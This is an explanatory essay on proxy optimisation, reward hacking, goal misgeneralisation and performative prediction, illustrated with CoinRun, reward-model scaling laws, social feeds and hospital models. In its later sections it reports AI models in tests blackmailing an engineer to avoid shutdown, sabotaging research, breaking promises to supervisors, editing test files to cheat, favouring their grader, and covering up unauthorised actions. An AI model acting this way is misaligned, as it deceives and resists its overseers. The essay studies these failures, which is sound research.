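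Even then, the winner is on average no worse than a random candidate, because a higher V can only raise a candidate's score. Optimisation does harm when whatever raises the error tends to lower V. A student who practises exam technique instead of studying the subject may gain marks but know less. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

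### Is any proxy completely safe?

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the real goal but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They consider policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) what it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

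J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a switch from π to π′ would look like an improvement by the proxy and would really make things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot settles on a fixed list of rooms, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

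The previously safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2. If the robot instead cleans the attic and bedroom on a random 60% of days, and nothing on the others, its average proxy score rises to 1.2 but the average value of its work falls to 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system may use any policy, including random ones, and neither reward treats all policies as equally good, then the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Under these conditions, a proxy that leaves something out or ignores fine distinctions can mislead. The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

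With a finite list of policies, safe proxies that differ from the true reward usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point by adding a condition that excludes, among other cases, a list of two policies. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, any proxy that distinguishes them must rank them the same way or the opposite way.

The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. For example, it counts cases where a policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking has occurred if a system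 optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a comparison policy. For a self-driving car, that policy could be typical human driving.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers cannot write down everything that makes an answer good, so they ask people to choose the better of two answers, many thousands of times, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model. The reward model's score is U, and what people would really think of the answers is V.

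Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for a reward model's score. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices between answers. They then had a language model write n answers to each prompt and picked the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

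A simple formula fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β how quickly the benefit fades. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers are from the language model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers would give the largest gain, 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 would give only 0.75, so the extra computing would make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

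Independent normal errors would only slow the improvement, not cause a decline, so Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons. A closely related formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods.

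More data allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem much like the employer's, as a choice among candidates with normally distributed quality. They prove that

gain in V ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the developer could gain from optimising harder. If the other term is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks doing harm.

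In their experiments, which again used a large model in place of people, the highest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Under this law, using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain the language model.

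Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also favour something that nobody thought to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of using metaphors about goblins and other creatures to the training for Nerdy, one of its optional personalities. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, and the reward meant to encourage it also tended to give higher scores to answers with these metaphors.

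OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute frequency, so "goblin" may still have been rare.

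The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher for the answers with those words.

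The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose in training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, does not necessarily confine that behaviour to the situation in which it was rewarded. The company also reused models' answers as examples in later training. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not describe training a model without the reward for comparison, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation.

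OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for Codex, its coding tool, that banned mentions of the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

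The goblins were mostly harmless, and they didn't show up as a drop in any test score. The same sort of mistake can be more serious, as when OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

### What people click on and what they want

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent looking. They can argue that this gives people what they want, and economists have often trusted what people do over what they say. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this argument on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see more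 tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets worse, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

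The study shows that more engagement need not mean more satisfaction, but both differences in what users said they wanted are small, and it doesn't show that the ranking made anyone's life worse. The users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers saw each feed at only one point in time.

When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by what users said they wanted, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. If a feed is partly meant to expose people to other views, stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy.

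A newer study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, likewise found that the algorithm amplified engaging posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm shows them more such posts as a result. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it with an experiment.

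### When is a proxy good enough?

Nobody can measure health or satisfaction directly, so designers have to use proxies, and a decent proxy is usually much better than nothing. In the hiring example, the test raised the expected quality of the chosen candidate from 0 to 2.3. Even the health tool did some good. Patients at its 97th percentile had about four or five active chronic illnesses, compared with averages of 1.2 for White patients and 1.9 for Black patients. Choosing patients by lottery would have helped fewer of the sickest people in either group.

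Optimising a proxy generally helps as long as its errors are modest and unrelated to the goal, and the options that score well resemble those on which people checked it. It starts to do harm when raising the proxy further sets back the real goal more than it advances it. Light optimisation is less likely to reach that point. An employer who picks the best of ten candidates is unlikely to encounter a rare, extreme error in the proxy, but a program that searches millions of options may well find one.

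The proxy score can't be used to detect when further optimization has started to hurt the real goal. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it kept rising while the gold score fell. Someone has to measure the goal separately, at least on a sample of cases. For the health tool, this meant counting illnesses already in the hospital's records. Michigan could have checked MiDAS, which treated a mismatch between two reports as a sign of fraud, by investigating a few hundred of its findings before sending out penalties.

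Adding more measures can help, but it cannot remove a real conflict between them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised the score for coherence, or how well the items in a group belong together, by creating more and smaller groups. At the deeper levels, many groups contained a single item, which made the hierarchy useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three targets at once, and the engineers concluded that the targets conflicted and further tuning would not help.

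## Can a system rewarded for the right thing learn the wrong goal?

The health tool and the goblins went wrong because the measured objective differed from what people wanted. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is correct. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training case, the reward cannot favour the intended one.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal other than the intended one and pursues it competently once the cases change. It combines the two earlier problems, because the system learns a proxy and a distribution shift then separates that proxy from the real goal. In this case the proxy comes from training rather than from the designers. Goal misgeneralisation is also a form of underspecification, since the training data fit both goals equally well.

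The reward a system earns after deployment helps to tell these failures apart. With a specification error, the system can keep earning a high reward for something its designers did not want. With goal misgeneralisation, the reward falls because it correctly measures what the designers wanted, but the system is pursuing a different goal. The reward also falls if the system loses its competence, but then the system gets stuck or acts aimlessly.

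### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained a neural network to play it from the picture on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted the network to do.

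The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The network still avoided hazards and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

The network often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline player, included to show how often a player would meet the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the trained network may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It had probably not learned to look for coins at all, though someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that it had partly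 learned to.

### Varying the right thing

Langosco and colleagues then trained more networks, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and doing so in more levels helped further.

A rough calculation shows how weak a signal was enough. A player that ignores the coin misses about 45% of randomly placed ones, going by the follow-up's baseline. If every coin is at the end of its level, ignoring coins costs nothing. If 2% are placed at random, it costs

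0.02 × 45% ≈ 0.9%

of the available reward. That is a tiny loss, but training repeats it over millions of steps, and looking for the coin avoids it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting network could still find coins anywhere. Limited variation in position was less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese in the top right corner, and it headed for that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a small area near the corner helped, but the network kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

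The original CoinRun network trained on 100,000 different levels, but that variety didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had deliberately fixed it there. A developer who doesn't know which coincidence a system has learned may add a great deal of data in which the same coincidence still holds.

Designers may not always have decided what they want. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the researchers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the reward was consistent with either goal.

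### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun network had no goal at all and had merely learned to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction precise. They compare two explanations of a path through an environment. One is that an agent was trying to maximise some reward, and the other is that a "device" was following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the intended reward is low and, on average,

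probability of the path given an agent > probability of the path given a device

This worked well on a small grid where the possible goals were the squares. A path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 6.7% for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. But the researchers generated these paths by formula to imitate each kind of failure, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the claim that the system learned a goal rests on their interpretation of its behaviour.

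Some of their own results support the sceptic. The network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, as the critic's estimates would suggest, it would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times it reached the wall, it ran straight through. If these were goals, the actor and the critic had different ones, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

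In another game, a network earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were made plentiful, the network collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had collected. This behavior looks more like attraction to the shape of a key than a plan to get keys.

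Either a wrong goal or a habit can make the agent miss the coin, but the difference matters for predicting what a system will do next. A system with a goal should find another route when its usual one is blocked, while one with only a habit may fail. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. This argument is weaker if the system has learned only a tendency to move right.

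### Language models and their graders

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores each answer. A model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader scores highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both goals lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of joint work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, gives an example where they differ. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

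The researchers picked that example for effect. Telling a model what its grader wants is also a poor test, because the model may treat the information as a trap. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a less direct method. The team generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader favoured one style of code and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. A second set swapped these preferences. The team trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference.

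The styles had no right answer. One was the choice between single and double quotation marks. For any style f, the measure is

grader gap = share of answers in style f when the grader favours f − share in style f when the grader favours the opposite

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the leadership. The two parties' preferences must conflict because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, the models tended to infer that the others shared it. A model that switched to double quotation marks might then have been trying to please its users.

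Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against the leadership, users or a fictional European law. The gap changed little when two of those three were set against each other. It grew clearly on some sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on others.

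A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
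|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more striking, because the late version kept its word more often than the early one when its training documents indicated that the grader would reward honesty. In both columns, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A similar pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

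The late version might just be better at absorbing documents. That would enlarge an existing preference for the grader without creating one between, say, users and the leadership, so the small gaps between the other parties do not rule it out. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately and concluded that it could not adequately explain the growth. They also note that they studied a single training run, mostly with short tasks, and had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

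They checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please users, the grader and the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files. On one choice of code style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

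The first of these results is hard to explain as a narrow habit. A habit of editing test files would not make a model choose the code style that its grader supposedly liked, and the documents never mentioned test files. "Goal" may still be too strong a word, because the method only measures how far a model's behaviour depends on information about its grader. It does not show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward.

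### When more variety makes it worse

In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training broke its link with the end of the level. Varied training may not prevent reward-seeking in the same way, because developers cannot create a training case in which satisfying the grader earns a low score. The grader sets the score. More variety could even help reward-seeking generalize, since it works in every environment.

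In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

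A much simpler invented model shows why. Suppose a system has 12 rounds of training, divided equally among N environments. In each environment it can succeed either by a local habit that works only there or by working out what the grader wants. Each approach has a weight, and the system uses it in proportion to that weight. Every round doubles the weight of both approaches that work in that environment. A local habit starts at 1 and doubles 12/N times. Reward-seeking starts at only 0.001, but it doubles in all 12 rounds, so

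weight of reward-seeking ÷ weight of a local habit = 0.001 × 2^(12 − 12/N)

| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of reward-seeking | Share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4.1 | 34% |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 4.1 | 67% |

Every row has the same amount of training and the same final weight of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking comes to dominate because the local habits are practiced less.

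The example assumes that reward-seeking works as well as a good habit everywhere, but a model may guess wrongly about its grader or waste effort on guessing. "Do what the user wants" is also a general strategy, and variety would strengthen it too wherever the grader rewards it. Variety therefore discourages narrow habits but doesn't guarantee which general strategy replaces them. The example also lets a rare strategy grow as fast as a common one, whereas a real model gets little practice at something it rarely tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which make a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning more important.

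*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to examine how much variety is needed to make up for a rare start. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the training runs in which reward-seeking wins from those in which it loses. For example, if a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs three times as much variety, one that starts out a hundred times rarer needs about nine times as much. Such a relation would allow reward-seeking to win from a very rare start, but we can't infer from a toy model where the boundary lies for a real language model.

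### Training that carried over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the cases used to teach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers doubt that Anthropic had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas involved using tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned about AI from general text, including science fiction. In one test, the models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

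Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
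| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer because blackmail is wrong gives the same answer as one that merely passes over the opportunity, so a model can't learn the difference from the answer alone. Training on advice, where the user faced the dilemma and the model used no tools, least resembled the test but worked as well as 28 times as much direct training. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

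The advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Direct training on the dilemmas lowered the test score without a matching improvement in the audit. Such training is risky because the test can then no longer detect a problem that remains. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

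In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories centred on blackmail, yet the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That training used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the result does not show whether the benefit would survive heavy training on programming, during which the o3 checkpoints became more responsive to their grader.

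Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and the most obvious one was among those that generalised poorly. A few carefully made datasets can generalise well even if most training does not.

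The two differ in outlook. Kutasov and colleagues found the results on production models encouraging and expected more of the same training to keep helping, though they acknowledged the methods might work less well on more capable models. Lindsey wrote after Anthropic had released such models. Neither quantifies "often" by reporting what share of attempts at alignment training carried over to new situations.

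### From experiments to released systems

Most of this evidence comes from systems that researchers built or altered to make an effect visible. Langosco and colleagues arranged the CoinRun levels so that the two goals would require different behavior. The o3 checkpoints are more informative because they came from a real training run, but OpenAI did not release them, they had no safety training, and the researchers had trained them on false documents. Redwood's two models had learned to cheat in training that rewarded cheating.

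Two of the comparison models were publicly available. Before Redwood's training, gpt-oss-120b already clearly favoured the grader on one choice of code style, while Kimi K2.5 hardly did. Both had first gone through the document training, but the documents were about OpenAI and may have had little effect on Kimi K2.5, which another company made. Still, reward-seeking seems to vary a lot between released models, and the o3 results may not apply to all of them.

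Claude Sonnet 4's 22% comes from a released model before any extra training, but the dilemmas were fictional and designed to tempt it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary conversations. If the researchers are right that the safety training had not covered such situations, the result also isn't a clear case of a wrong goal learned from a right reward. Some evidence also comes from the training of released models. According to an Anthropic report cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. However, a model can be aware of a grader without tailoring its answers to it.

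Lindsey reports that, outside experiments, Claude and other AI systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Goal misgeneralisation could cause such incidents, but so could a badly chosen reward, an ambiguous instruction or a mistake. To tell these causes apart, investigators need to know what the training rewarded and what led the model to act as it did. Developers have the training records, but Lindsey's team is still working on methods for finding out what led a model to act, by examining its internal activity as well as what it writes.

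## What if the algorithm changes the world it predicts?

A model can also cause the shift that makes it wrong. A rain forecast does not affect the rain, but a forecast that oil will cost $20 more next week can set off buying that pushes the price up further. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why hospital predictions are hard to judge. Hospitals want predictions so that staff can act on them, and those actions change the outcome.

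### Retraining on a moving target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model in use and Q(θ) the cases that result from using it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

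PR(θ) = average loss of θ on Q(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on Q(θ), the cases that this model brought about. Developers who retrain a stable model on those cases get the same model back.

Suppose the model publishes a single number θ, and the outcome then averages 10 + eθ, where e is the strength of the prediction's influence. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + eθ. This is a sensible response to the latest data, but it shifts the average again, which makes another retraining necessary. If e = 0.5 and θ starts at 0, the predictions go to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20, where retraining no longer changes them because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If e = 1.5, they go to 10, 25 and 47.5, and keep growing.

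Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. If the prediction only moves outcomes up or down, ε is the absolute value of e. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is why the gap in the example halves every time. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

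When e is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers another way. With e = −1.5 the stable prediction is 4, but each full retraining overshoots it by more than the last. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. Moving only halfway to the new average each time gives predictions of 5, 3.75 and 4.06, which soon settle at 4. Slowing down does not help when e is 1.5, because any increase in the prediction raises the outcome by more.

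### Accurate and harmful

The stable forecast of 20 is exactly right on average, so checking its accuracy would reveal no error. But if the outcome is the number of defaults per hundred loans, the bank's predictions have doubled defaults from 10 to 20. Performative risk measures only how well a model predicts, and a prediction can be stable even when the outcome is bad.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the published probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which is correct, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% is wrong, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. But its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Stable and optimal models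 are close to each other when the model's influence on outcomes is weak and the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It used to treat all of them, but now treats only those a model expects to survive longest. These patients tend to have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

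In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 20% in the fast group. The new policy lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%, but it raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

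Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because if its predicted risks remain correct, acting on them has not changed anyone's risk.

Retraining can make this kind of harm worse. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. This patient and others like them die without it, and the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records will not show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

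### When success looks like failure

Now suppose a model helps patients and has the same figures as the warning system in the label-shift example. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them plus 90 others. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations in that group.

| | Before staff act on the alarms | After |
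|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 170 | 40 of 170 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 830 | 20 of 830 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Share of alarms that look correct | 47% | 24% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The model has not changed, and 40 people have avoided a crisis. If the treatment worked perfectly, measured sensitivity and the share of correct alarms would both be zero.

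*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a published hospital model by adding invented treatments to real records. The more often staff treated flagged patients and the better the treatment worked, the further the measured AUROC fell. The paper also proves that the figure in the last row of the table stays the same as long as the model affects care only through its alarms. A fall in that figure would therefore be a better sign of trouble than a fall in sensitivity.

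Their method for correcting the other figures amounts to adding the prevented cases back. In the example, sensitivity becomes (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 40) = 80%, and the share of correct alarms becomes (40 + 40) ÷ 170 = 47%. But the hospital has to know that treatment prevented 40 cases. Estimating that number from records requires assuming that the records include everything that influenced both who got treatment and how patients fared, which nobody can test.

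Retraining on these records is riskier than misreading them. Suppose the model gives all 170 flagged patients a risk of 47%, and the ward acts on any risk above 30%. After a year of successful treatment, the recorded risk for such patients is 24%. A model retrained on these records will raise no alarm, because 24% is below the threshold. Without treatment, 80 of 170 such patients will deteriorate, and the next retraining will restore the alarms. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes the danger as "updating away useful signals".

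No single prediction is stable on this ward, because the outcome jumps at the treatment threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the early theory's assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice", partly because doctors and schools often act on thresholds. They show that a random mixture of models can always be stable, even where no single model is. On this ward, a mixture could put the risk just above 30% for nearly three-quarters of the patients, chosen at random, and just below it for the rest. The records would then average 30%, so retraining would not change the predictions, but the random draw would leave more than a quarter of the patients untreated. The number of releases needed to find such a mixture also grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable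 parameters, which makes the method impractical for large neural networks.

The best estimate of the damage from retraining comes from a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the model worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. Even without retraining, the death model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when the team built it after a kidney injury model was already in use, because use of the kidney model had changed the records. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No method of updating worked in every case, and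 the team suggests that hospitals may have to record when staff used a model.

### Police patrols and the crimes they find

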